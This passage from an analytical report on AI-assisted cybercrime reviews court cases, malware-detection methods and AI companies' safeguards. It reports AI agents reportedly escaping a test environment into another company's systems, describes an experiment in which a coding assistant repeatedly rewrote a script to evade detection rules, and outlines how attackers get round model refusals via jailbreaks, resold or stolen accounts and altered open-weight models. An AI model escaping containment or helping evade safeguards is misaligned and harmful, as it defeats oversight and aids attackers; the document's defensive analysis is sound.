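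A case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), listed under "no-code malware", fits the July warning more closely. According to a security blog's summary, *Based on Anthropic’s August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), someone in the UK used AI to develop ransomware and marketed it to other criminals, but appeared unable to build its complex parts alone. Anthropic can see what users ask its models, so its judgement of this person's ability is more credible than one based on the finished program.

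The seller's case shows that AI can help people who can't write malware themselves. But it barely weakens the economic argument, because criminals could already buy ransomware and the seller's customers gained only another supplier. AI seems to have let someone sell ransomware who would otherwise have had to buy it. Whether that leads to more attacks depends on whether the product was cheaper or better than competing ransomware, or reached people who would not otherwise have bought any.

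In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who worked alone against European political parties, media and related organisations. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and built a service with tens of millions of records that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic describes these results in much more detail than the hacktivist's previous ability, but someone who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen AI access keys was probably not a beginner.

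In another of Anthropic's cases, investigators identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as students at a university's school of computing. One had interned at a security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. AI can greatly increase what such people achieve, but their success doesn't show what people without training can do with it.

### What arrests reveal

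Court cases are better evidence of an attacker's skill than a program or an abandoned server. Code may reflect the model's ability rather than the user's, but police can question suspects, examine their computers and find out what they studied and where they worked. If a case comes to trial, the defence can dispute their findings.

Criminal cases are imperfect evidence. Suspects may play down their skill to seem harmless or exaggerate it to impress, and police usually announce their findings before a court has tested them. Judges have to decide whether someone committed an offence, but they don't have to decide whether the person could have done it without AI. Only one of the Japanese and South Korean cases below has led to a reported conviction.

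The convicted man, Ryuki Hayashi, is the closest match to the unskilled attacker of the July warning. Arab News describes him as a former factory worker with no expertise in malware, who learned online how to question chatbots and put his requests to them indirectly. The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that police believed he had used his home computer and smartphone to combine what he found. The result resembled ransomware, but Hayashi failed to obtain another program he needed to use it, and police thought it had done no damage. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four, according to *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024).

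Hayashi's failure is weak evidence about what beginners can do now, because he made the program in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The case reached court only because police found the malware after arresting him and because making it was itself an offence. Many similar failures have probably gone undiscovered.

Japanese police have also arrested teenagers whose programs did work. The Japan Times (2025) reported on three boys aged 14 to 16 who were suspected of using other people's login details to obtain about 2,500 mobile phone subscriptions, which they sold for about ¥7.5 million. They used ChatGPT to make the program that obtained the subscriptions, but bought the stolen personal data online, according to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025). The data was already for sale, but the program had to work with one company's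 system.

A 17-year-old from Osaka allegedly used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. An 18-year-old arrested in July 2026 over the same attack denied parts of the allegations, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026).

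Children who hack with AI may already know how to program, so such cases don't prove that AI lets unskilled people hack. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* describes a boy who cancelled 46,812 accounts at the video service Bandai Channel in November 2025, in his third year of junior high school. He had started to learn programming in about the fourth grade. He found a flaw himself by studying the service's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to write a program that exploited it. A beginner would not have found the flaw, and so would not have known what to ask the chatbot for.

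The largest case, from South Korea, involves AI agents. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information and internal records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private schools. 유 (2026), in the Segye Ilbo newspaper article *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* ("'Anyone can hack' becomes reality..."), presented the alleged ringleader as self-taught, without a degree in information technology.

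That is accurate but misleading, because the 32-year-old was not a novice. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the suspect had studied arts and sports and claimed to have learned from YouTube videos and blogs, but had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022. Police said the suspect picked up hacking skills in that job, according to Yonhap's *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

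| Case | Known background | Alleged or proven result | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi | Former factory worker, no malware expertise | Malware that was never used | Convicted |
| Phone subscriptions | Three schoolboys, skill unknown | About 2,500 subscriptions | Arrested |
| Internet cafes | Schoolboy who enjoyed finding weaknesses | 7.25 million records | Juvenile court hearing |
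| Bandai Channel | Schoolboy, programmer since about fourth grade | 46,812 accounts cancelled | Arrested |
| South Korea | Three years of mock attacks at a security company | More than 90 organisations breached | Ringleader referred to prosecutors |

The one person known to lack relevant expertise achieved the least, and the former professional attacked the most organisations. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the tools improved so much between the first case and the last. But the known backgrounds of the successful suspects fit Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that AI mainly helps people who already have some skill.

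AI agents may help criminals a great deal. The Korean suspect started using a coding agent and the attack tool ARTEX at the end of August 2026 and breached 60 companies in the next 44 days, 何 reports. That leaves about 30 organisations for the preceding year, so the rate rose from about one breach every 12 days to more than one a day. The comparison is unusually informative because it covers the same person before and after adopting agents. It still can't isolate AI's effect, since the suspect had also gained a year's practice and may have had more help from the accomplices by then. Police may also have missed some earlier victims.

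### Silence on the forums

The forum data and the companies' reports could both be accurate. If 1,000 beginners attempted a crime with AI and 20 succeeded, researchers who read forums would mostly find complaints from the 980 who failed, while investigators at Amazon or Anthropic would publish the most striking of the 20 successes. The forum study can show that failure was common among people who posted there, and the companies' cases can show that some people of modest skill succeeded, but not how many did or, usually, whether they would have failed without AI. Arctic Wolf's finding that most of its samples came from unknown or less skilled people doesn't answer those questions either.

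Hughes and colleagues think that more success would have left traces. A forum user with a reliable way of making malware with AI could show it off for status or sell it, and a trade in guides and support would normally develop, as it did around earlier tools. But that trade arose because the earlier tools were hard to use. A beginner who gets stuck with a chatbot can ask it for help, and a method that anyone can get by asking is hard to sell. As chatbots get better at helping beginners, beginners therefore have less need to write on forums.

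The amount of discussion about AI is a poor measure of its use. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may reflect successful adoption. Yet they take the scarcity of talk about AI in hacking as a sign that it has not been adopted successfully. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because users reported early successes with articles and hardly any with hacking.

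The data also leave out invitation-only groups and private conversations, where more capable criminals may prefer to talk. The search terms were English words, abbreviations and product names, so a discussion in Russian or Korean would turn up only if it included one of them. The attacker in AWS's report wrote notes in Russian, and most of the arrests were in Japan and South Korea. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some criminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but expect a major change there would have reached the forums too.

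The study's timing is a bigger problem when applying it to the present. Its data cover the first coding agents but end seven weeks before the Korean suspect adopted them, and before most of the known ARTEX control panels appeared. The forum findings fit the controlled tests of 2025 chatbots, but RAND's later test suggests that beginners will do much better with agents. The published cases don't yet confirm this, because the agent users whose backgrounds are known (the Korean suspect and the Chinese students) already had experience or training.

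## Does AI-written malware get past security software?

Someone who gets a working script from a chatbot still has to run it, usually on a computer with security software. Huntress argued in July that AI also helps attackers get past this software, because signature detection can't recognise a script that has never existed before. That is true of the simplest signatures, but broader ones can match programs nobody has seen before, and security products commonly combine signatures with other methods.

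### Why signatures depend on repetition

The simplest signature is a hash, a string of characters that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. After an antivirus company examines a malicious file, it adds the hash to a list, and its software blocks any file whose hash is on that list. This hardly ever blocks an innocent file, because two different files practically never share a hash, but it catches only exact copies of listed files.

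Other signatures describe part of a file, such as an unusual phrase, a web address or a sequence of instructions. Analysts often write them in YARA, a language for such patterns that can combine several conditions in one rule. A YARA rule can still match after an attacker renames the file or edits some of its lines. A broad rule catches more new versions than a narrow one, but also flags more harmless programs. Hashes and YARA rules are both static methods, which examine a file without running it, so they can stop a program before it does damage.

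Both methods work as well as they do because attackers reuse code. Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting vibe-coded malware*, a study from University College Cork, that attackers are short of time and skilled programmers, so they build malware from toolkits and existing parts. Programs built from the same parts look alike. Defenders share their rules, so malware that one organisation has found soon becomes recognisable at many others.

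If an attacker uses one program against 500 organisations and antivirus companies add a signature for it after the tenth attack, that signature can protect the other 490. If a model instead writes a different program for each organisation, a signature that matches only exact copies protects nobody, because the attacker never reuses the program. A rule that matched something common to all 500 programs would restore most of the protection. Whether AI defeats signatures therefore depends on how much AI-written programs have in common.

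Arctic Wolf found that a meaningful share of AI-assisted malware still reuses servers, fragments of code and other recognisable parts. It calls signatures an essential first layer of defence, although they had missed 39% of its AI-assisted samples when it collected them. It found those samples with YARA rules, but rules that look for a chatbot's style are better suited to collecting samples for research than to deciding what to block.

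### Unique files are older than chatbots

Exact matching had been inadequate for decades before Huntress' warning. Around 1990, virus writers began making polymorphic viruses, which change their own code whenever they copy themselves. Criminals later sold services that automatically repackaged customers' malware to change its appearance. Anyone who wrote a short script by hand also had a file that was on no list of known malware. Antivirus companies responded by looking for features that versions of the same malware shared and by watching what programs did.

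AI can make versions of a malicious program differ more than repackaging does. Repackaging usually leaves the original program intact, so security software that gets past the packaging finds familiar code. A model can rewrite the whole program differently, which may leave no familiar code to find.

Coding assistants also change who can produce new versions. Roedig and colleagues describe the disguises in their experiment as common, but say that a low-skilled attacker would have struggled to apply them without a well-known example or a toolkit. Signatures are good at recognising such examples and toolkits. With a coding assistant, the same attacker can ask for a new version in a sentence. Skilled groups gain less, since they could already write or buy malware that no signature matched.

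Many attackers will get unique files without trying to, because a chatbot rarely gives two people exactly the same program. Someone who asks only for a script that lists a company's computers receives one with its own hash. The intruder of 3 June may not have thought about signatures.

Britain's NCSC had expected attackers to go further than this. According to ISMS.online's summary of the agency's forecast to 2027, attackers would experiment with automation to update their malware rapidly and evade detection. The agency thought defenders without AI would then find threats harder to identify and track.

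### The Cork experiment

Roedig and colleagues tested such rapid rewriting on a small scale. They posed as an attacker with little programming knowledge and asked the coding assistant Cursor for a script that would find a particular folder, compress its contents and send the result to a web server. Real thieves steal passwords and company files in much the same way. The researchers used a made-up folder and a server on the same computer, so the script could not steal anything.

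Next, the researchers had Cursor build a simple detector that applied YARA rules, and write a rule that flagged the script. They then asked for a second version that did the same job without matching the rule, and Cursor produced one. They had Cursor update the rules to catch this version too, then let it repeat the cycle five more times, for a total of seven versions including the original. Each of the six later versions evaded the detector until Cursor updated the rules.

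The simulated attacker knew the detection rules, which Roedig and colleagues consider realistic because security specialists publish many of their rules for others to use. This assumption is less realistic for the private rules in commercial products, though attackers can buy those products and see what they flag.

In the second half of the study, the researchers ran all seven versions and recorded their requests to the operating system. Programs normally depend on the operating system to open files, start other programs and send data over a network, so a record of these requests shows what a program does, whatever its code looks like. All seven versions started a program to compress the data, opened the folder and connected to the server. Some had disguised the folder's name in their code, but the record still showed it because the computer needed the real name to find the folder.

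The researchers got the same result with Falco, a free tool that watches Linux computers for suspicious activity. They gave it one rule to flag any program reading files in the test folder and another to flag connections to the test server. Every version triggered the same pattern of warnings, although the versions sent the data in different ways.

Roedig and colleagues conclude that defenders should rely less on static methods and more on behaviour. They describe an imbalance in which defenders spend a lot of effort on each new rule while attackers generate the next version with little. But in their experiment defence took just as little effort, since Cursor also wrote the new rules on request. The defender's disadvantage was instead that each rule came only after the version it was meant to stop.

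### What the experiment leaves open

The study involved one simple task, one coding assistant and seven scripts, so it can't show how often AI-written malware escapes detection. It also didn't test any commercial security product. Cursor wrote narrow rules for each script, and the researchers say a person would probably have made them more general to catch more variations. Analysts can also use tools that help them write rules by drawing on large collections of malicious and harmless files. The experiment shows that an AI tool can get past narrow rules it can test against, which is a much weaker result than getting past antivirus software.

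The behavioural rules had an easier test because whoever wrote them knew which folder the script would read and which server it would contact. A defender seldom knows the attacker's server in advance and has thousands of folders to protect. Rules for real use would have to be broader, so they would also react to backup programs and other software that legitimately copies files. The researchers ran no such software, so they could not measure how often either method raises false alarms.

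More importantly, the comparison was also one-sided because Cursor had six attempts at getting past the static rules and none aimed at Falco. A fairer test would have given it the same number of rounds against each. Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could have avoided the usual compression program, and they plan to study malware designed to evade behavioural monitoring. Their results show that behaviour stays the same when someone asks a model to change only the code, but not what happens when someone asks it to change the behaviour.

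Roedig and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. In 2023, Pa Pa and colleagues found that detection rates for malware written with ChatGPT varied between security products. One product missed every sample, even though it was a type of product designed to monitor activity on computers as well as scan files. In 2025, Acosta-Bermejo and colleagues used two methods to produce malware with AI models and submitted it to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. The products detected none of the malware from one method and consistently detected the malware from the other, so AI authorship alone evidently doesn't determine whether security software recognises a program.

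Static methods can also detect some malware that is new to them. Arctic Wolf tested its own security product in a laboratory on some of its samples. The product uses machine learning to judge a file by its structure instead of looking for an exact match, and it blocked most of the samples before they ran. Arctic Wolf gives no exact figure, chose the samples itself and sells the product. The samples also came from repositories that security companies use to improve their products, so the product may have been trained on some of them.

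Real intrusions provide little evidence on whether AI-written malware gets past security software. Symantec's retail case may be an example of AI-written code getting past software that had stopped familiar tools. But the intruders' earlier commands contained typing errors that the scripts did not, so the scripts may have succeeded simply because they ran correctly.

### Can a model hide what an attack does?

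Huntress begins its report by saying that AI can't "easily" change the underlying parts of an attack, a claim that has good support. It ends with a stronger claim, recommending products that catch "the underlying actions that no LLM can hide".

A program that lists an organisation's users has to request the list from the domain controller, whether a person or an AI wrote it. One that steals a file has to read it and move it somewhere else. The NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers are trying to achieve, and as long as their goals stay the same, they will need many of the same steps. Arctic Wolf's samples left traces at several points when its analysts ran them, and Sophos' monitoring flagged the Slack-controlled tool built with Claude as soon as it reached a monitored machine.

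Defenders also choose what to record. According to Martin, the NCSC argues in its annual review that defenders will keep a structural advantage as AI develops because they run the systems, can install monitoring, and can define acceptable behaviour. The agency adds that they will benefit from this advantage only if they invest in using it.

Huntress' recovery of the June script is weaker support than it seems. The analysts rebuilt the script from a log that contained the text of its code, so the log recorded what the attacker ran but not directly what happened as a result. It shows that this intruder left a complete copy of the script behind. Investigators can learn a lot from such a log after an attack, but it can help stop an attack only if a person or program reads it in time.

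#### Ordinary work looks similar

Administrators also list users and computers, and the program that the June intruder used to copy files to the cloud is legitimate, so the same action can be theft or routine maintenance. As an invented example, suppose that a company's staff and software make 2,000 large directory queries a month and an intruder makes one. If a rule flags the intruder and 1% of the legitimate queries, analysts receive 21 alerts, and only one is real. If it flags 10% of the legitimate queries, they receive 201, and an analyst who has dismissed the previous 150 may well dismiss the real one too. Any rule that flags a common action has this problem.

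Programmers' own AI tools set off 25 false alarms at Sophos' customers. Coding agents run commands and open files quickly, as some attackers do. As more employees use these agents, it may become harder to say what normal activity on a computer looks like.

Looking at events in combination helps to detect malware. Many programs read sensitive files and many contact outside servers, but fewer do one immediately after the other. Falco judges each event separately, so Roedig and colleagues had to recognise the pattern in its warnings themselves. This was easy because the events were close together and nothing else was going on. On a busy network, separate software has to link the events, and an attacker can make that harder by waiting between steps.

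#### Attackers can change their behaviour

The June script collected everything at once and did nothing to hide its activity, and the agents that officials have seen since September behave similarly. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks this makes them easy to detect, but warns that future tools may prioritize stealth. Detection is therefore easy partly because of choices that attackers can change, and they are likely to change them if noisy attacks stop working.

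Some attackers target the monitoring software itself. In one case Sophos reported, an attacker used Cursor to develop tools for avoiding detection. AI sped up both the writing and the testing, though a person directed the work. The attacker's actions still take place, but a model can in practice help hide them, either by helping the attacker find a less conspicuous way to reach the same goal or by helping build a tool that interferes with the software meant to report them. The stronger version of Huntress' claim is therefore wrong.

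#### Some machines have no monitoring

The Slack-controlled tool is usually counted as a success for behavioural detection, but it reached the machines Sophos monitored late in the intrusion. The attacker had come in through a flaw in a custom web application on an unmonitored device, and there ran commands to explore the system, tried to collect credentials and set up a hidden connection into the network. The alarms came only when the attacker moved on to the monitored machines.

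Routers, cameras and smart home devices often have too little computing power for elaborate monitoring. Roedig and colleagues chose a type of script common in attacks on these devices, which they say need lightweight behavioural tools. Until then, many devices will keep relying on static rules, if they have any protection at all.

### Defences that don't depend on recognising the script

AI contributed one step to the June intrusion, and defenders had several chances to stop it that did not depend on recognising new code.

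| Step on 3 June | New to defenders? | Defences that could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a stolen password | No | A second login check that a thief can't easily pass |
| Mapping the directory | New script, familiar purpose | Alerts on sudden bulk queries; allowing only approved scripts |
| Copying files to cloud storage | No | Alerts on connections that a server doesn't normally make |
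| Searching for shared folders | No, a known tool | Signatures; accounts with access only to what they need |

The last row shows that signatures are still useful on the same network where a new script escapes them. Approving scripts in advance, which Arctic Wolf offers as a product feature, can stop the new scripts that signatures miss. The software blocks every script that nobody has approved, so it doesn't have to determine whether an unfamiliar one is malicious. However, administrators must get their own scripts approved before they can use them.

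#### Passwords and remote access

The first row probably mattered most. Huntress mentions no second login check, and if the organisation had none, a good one might have kept the intruder out. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends checks that resist phishing, which typically use a physical security key or a passkey stored on a person's device. These methods work only with the genuine site, whereas a fake site can trick someone into typing in a code from a text message. CISA also recommends removing older login methods, which may let an intruder bypass the new check.

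It also recommends giving accounts, and the programs that run on a network, only the permissions they need. Limiting permissions would have done little against the mapping script, because Active Directory lets ordinary accounts read so much of the directory. But it could have reduced how many files the intruder was able to reach afterwards.

#### Exposure and patching

CISA tells organisations to connect fewer systems directly to the internet and to install security updates promptly, starting with those that fix the most dangerous flaws. It says they should consider disconnecting any system they can't update in time. Sophos advises its customers to test and patch old or custom-built web applications, the kind the Slack tool's user broke in through.

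Faster patching has become more urgent since July because organisations have more updates to install and less time to install them, not because of scripts like the one Huntress found. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems, according to The Record. The agency's annual review says that even state-linked attackers often exploit flaws for which a patch has been available for some time. Faster patching would not have stopped the June intruder, who had a working password and did not need to exploit a flaw.

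#### Monitoring, and who recommends it

Sophos tells organisations to close gaps in monitoring "before anything else". Its own case shows why, but Sophos also sells the monitoring and benefits when customers add devices. Huntress and Arctic Wolf also sell the kinds of detection they recommend.

Official bodies, which don't sell such products, support much of the advice. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) reports that the American agency, in an alert written with Canada's cyber security centre, tells organisations to gather their logs in a central system that attackers can't tamper with. Huntress sells this type of system, but the recommendation doesn't depend on any particular supplier. CISA also recommends alerts for bursts of activity, unusual outgoing connections and security tools that somebody has switched off. The last alert is useful because attackers interfere with monitoring.

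The official bodies emphasised prevention more than Huntress' July report did, which dealt mainly with detection. The NCSC said in November that established best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It was writing about agents, but the point applies at least as well to a script that a person runs by hand. So an organisation with old systems exposed to the internet and no second login check would probably gain more from fixing those weaknesses than from replacing its antivirus software.

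Officials haven't given up on signatures either. In early December the FBI listed 102 internet addresses linked to recent attacks, Constantin reports, along with signs of the agent tool ARTEX. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) explains that some ARTEX attacks can be recognised by the tool's name in file names or in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. Attackers can change these labels, and an address may later pass to an innocent user, so the agency advises checking addresses before blocking them. But thousands of people have installed ARTEX, and some haven't removed its name, so defenders have regained some of the repetition that signatures need.

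The FBI also describes behaviour that may reveal an AI agent, such as making decisions very fast, quickly changing requests that have failed, and immediately using newly found passwords. A person watching a screen may respond too slowly. Constantin writes that the agency wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but leave decisions about payments to a person.

Automatic containment could have helped in June, when about half an hour passed between the mapping script and the copying of files. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive, because software that cuts off an administrator in the middle of a repair can cause an outage, while an analyst who looks into a false alarm loses only a few minutes. Before organisations let software act without waiting for a person, they have to learn what their administrators, backup programs and coding agents normally do.

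## What do AI companies do to prevent it, and does it work?

An organisation can react to a malicious script only when someone tries to run it. The company whose model writes the script could act earlier, by refusing the request or noticing who is asking. The script of 3 June shows why that is hard.

### The dual-use problem

The intruder presumably asked a chatbot for a program that lists an organisation's users and computers and saves the result. Administrators need such lists to find forgotten accounts or prepare a move to new servers, and penetration testers need them too. All three could type the same request and get the same program, so the intruder didn't have to reveal that they had no permission to be on the network.

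This is the dual-use problem, in which the same knowledge or tool serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code and may want either to repair them or to break in.

A model can't check what someone says a list of users is for. Suppose that 10,000 people a month ask for such a script and 10 of them are intruders. Refusing all 10,000 would do more harm than good, because it would turn away 9,990 people with a good reason to ask, and the 10 intruders could still download BloodHound.

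Other requests are easier to judge, since very few people have a legitimate need for new ransomware. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now come with automatic blocks on prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic handles riskier dual-use work separately. A script that lists a directory probably counts as neither prohibited activity nor riskier dual-use work.

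Companies can also look for signs of an attack across a whole conversation. A user who pastes in someone else's password, asks for a map of the network and then wants to copy files out unnoticed gives the company much stronger evidence of an attack than any one of those requests would. An agent leaves even more evidence because the model takes part in every step, so if attackers use a commercial model, its provider has a better chance of recognising an agent attack than a request for one script.

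### Refusals

Developers train models to decline clearly malicious requests and answer the rest. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for computer security in February 2026, to refuse requests for tasks such as stealing login details.

OpenAI had more reason to rely on refusals by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), this was the first model it rated "Critical" for computer security. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

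National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports OpenAI's tests of its models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

A user who keeps trying would have a better than 8.5% chance of getting an answer. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has correctly interpreted a request will usually refuse it again, and a user may learn from each refusal. Several participants in RAND's trial got their answers only after repeated attempts. But each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the user, and most attacks need more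 than one answer.

The 91.5% figure also doesn't account for how often Astra refuses legitimate requests. It means little without that rate, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. National CIO Review says the protections may occasionally interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. These descriptions are too imprecise to compare easily with a percentage.

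An operation can continue after a chatbot refuses a request. Anthropic describes a Russian-directed propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic whose operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The refusal prevented what was probably the most dangerous part, but the campaign continued until Anthropic removed the account. An attacker who can't get ransomware from a model may similarly settle for a script that copies files.

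### Automatic monitoring

Companies also run separate programs, called classifiers, that rate what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag the account for an investigator. Anthropic also uses probes, which check a model's internal calculations, rather than its words, for warning signs. Unlike a refusal, monitoring can cover many requests over days or weeks.

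According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic needs that wider view because the most dangerous users stand out less by the techniques they ask about than by having agents carry out many stages of an attack. The company is therefore developing ways to detect such chains of actions.

Legitimate users lose some privacy to monitoring, and false alarms interrupt their work. Security staff are especially likely to trigger false alarms, since they handle malware and discuss real attacks. OpenAI warned in February that its monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the systems, but it did not say how many people would be affected or how often.

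OpenAI has tested its safeguards against one real event. During an experiment, some of its AI agents reportedly escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, knowing what had happened. The incident also involved a model under test rather than a criminal, who would adapt to the safeguards.

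Anthropic reports that it found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says Mythos' safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful work.

The safeguards may well deserve some of the credit, but there are other explanations. Anthropic studied its most capable model before releasing it more widely, so fewer criminals had a chance to misuse it. Many attackers also didn't need a stronger model, because the older ones did what they wanted. And Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

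The older models also had safeguards, but these did not prevent serious operations. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard used Claude to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild any program they detected. Anthropic's investigation identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. Misuse reports cover only operations that monitoring caught late, so they can't show how often it catches them immediately.

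### Account bans

When an AI company concludes that a customer is an attacker, it closes the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how this usually works. The company learns of suspicious activity from its own tools, partners or public sources, and investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they are. After the ban, Anthropic uses the findings to improve its other safeguards.

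A mistaken ban can be worse for a legitimate user than a mistaken refusal. A programmer can reword a refused question, but a business that has built its product on a model may have to stop work until someone reviews the ban.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 of these accounts (67%) had sought help developing malware, and almost as many had wanted to disguise files or information. Google's analysts, by contrast, had ranked research and troubleshooting first among attackers' uses of AI. Both findings can be true, because asking for malware is one of the surest ways to get banned, while researching a company's staff may never attract attention.

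Over the year, requests involving account discovery, which means listing the accounts on a system or network, rose by 8.9%. The June script listed accounts in this way. But techniques for attacking Active Directory were rare in the data. Attackers may not ask for them often, or the requests may look so much like an administrator's that they don't lead to a ban.

The effect of the bans is less clear. The median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques, which suggests that its user got a good deal of help before the ban. But Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, so they left out users whom Anthropic had stopped after one or two requests.

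The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The bans evidently didn't keep dangerous users away, though the company's detection may also have improved. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the banned users came back under another name or went to another company, so it's unclear how many attackers the 832 bans stopped and how many they only briefly interrupted.

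### Fuller access for verified professionals

If a request doesn't reveal who is asking, a company can check the user instead. OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals for defensive work, and teams that need even more permissive models can apply for an invitation. Users still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also promised defenders $10 million in credits for using its models.

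By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had several levels of access. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, while verified defenders had more precise ones that allowed tasks such as analysing malware and deciding which flaws to repair first. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, which lets security staff continue dual-use work that the company restricts for others.

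This approach should reduce false refusals for those who qualify, but it takes time and requires them to give the company personal information. A bank's security team can easily show what it does, but an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may find that harder. An administrator who only occasionally needs help with security may never apply, and will keep running into the standard safeguards.

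Anthropic says that some groups also try to reach restricted models through the companies that sell access to them or test them, or through programmes for trusted users. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The same infrastructure was used to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but every attempt to reach the model failed. This is one of the clearest successes in the reports. However, Anthropic only had to limit access to a small group, which is much easier than deciding which of millions of customers have bad intentions.

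### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. It did so because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause will last until the classifiers improve and has already delayed some launches.

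Some press coverage confused the pause on model releases with a separate decision about training. Johnson's article begins with a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) apply to training the next model, and the pause on releases has no fixed end. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause more accurately.

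Amodei's statement is unusually strong evidence that the classifiers can't yet protect the company's models well enough, because a company that sells access to its models loses money by admitting this. It doesn't show that the classifiers have become worse. A filter that misses one harmful request in 20 may be acceptable for a model that writes simple scripts, but not for one that can break into well-protected systems. The pause covers only new models, so attackers can still misuse those already on the market.

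### What the safeguards miss

An attack like the one in June consists largely of tasks that administrators also do. If someone asks for help with each task separately, each request may look harmless. Cursor, for example, wrote the script that the Cork researchers requested. Monitoring over a longer period can connect such requests, but only if they come from the same account.

#### Resold and stolen access

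Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were getting access to the best commercial models through a growing trade in accounts. Some tools open accounts automatically under false identities, and others combine accounts at several AI companies into a single service. Groups linked to China had used or tried both kinds. If an AI company bans one account, a combined service can keep using the others. Many customers share these accounts, so the company can't easily tell which customer made which request.

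Google disables the accounts it finds and suggests that providers look for signs of these intermediaries in their network data. The trade is weak evidence that bans work, since attackers would have less reason to use disposable accounts if their own accounts lasted. But intermediaries also save money by exploiting free trials and sharing the cost of subscriptions, so some of their customers may just want cheaper access.

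Other attackers steal access keys, the codes a company's software uses to identify itself to an AI provider. The key's owner then pays for the attacker's use and appears to be responsible for it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the provider blocks a stolen key, both the attacker and the owner lose access. Anthropic advises customers to protect their keys as carefully as important passwords.

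Buyers of resold access can become victims too. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

#### Altered open-weight models

None of the safeguards described so far can control an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download it can alter it so that it stops refusing, and the developer can't take back their copies. Sophos says that altered versions of popular models are often available on public websites, so an attacker may only need to download one.

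Sophos found an example in the leaked internal chats of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group. In April 2026, somebody promoted an altered version of Qwen3.5 to the group's members. Sophos doesn't say whether any member used it in an attack, or whether it worked better than a commercial model would have.

### Do the safeguards mainly stop attackers or burden defenders?

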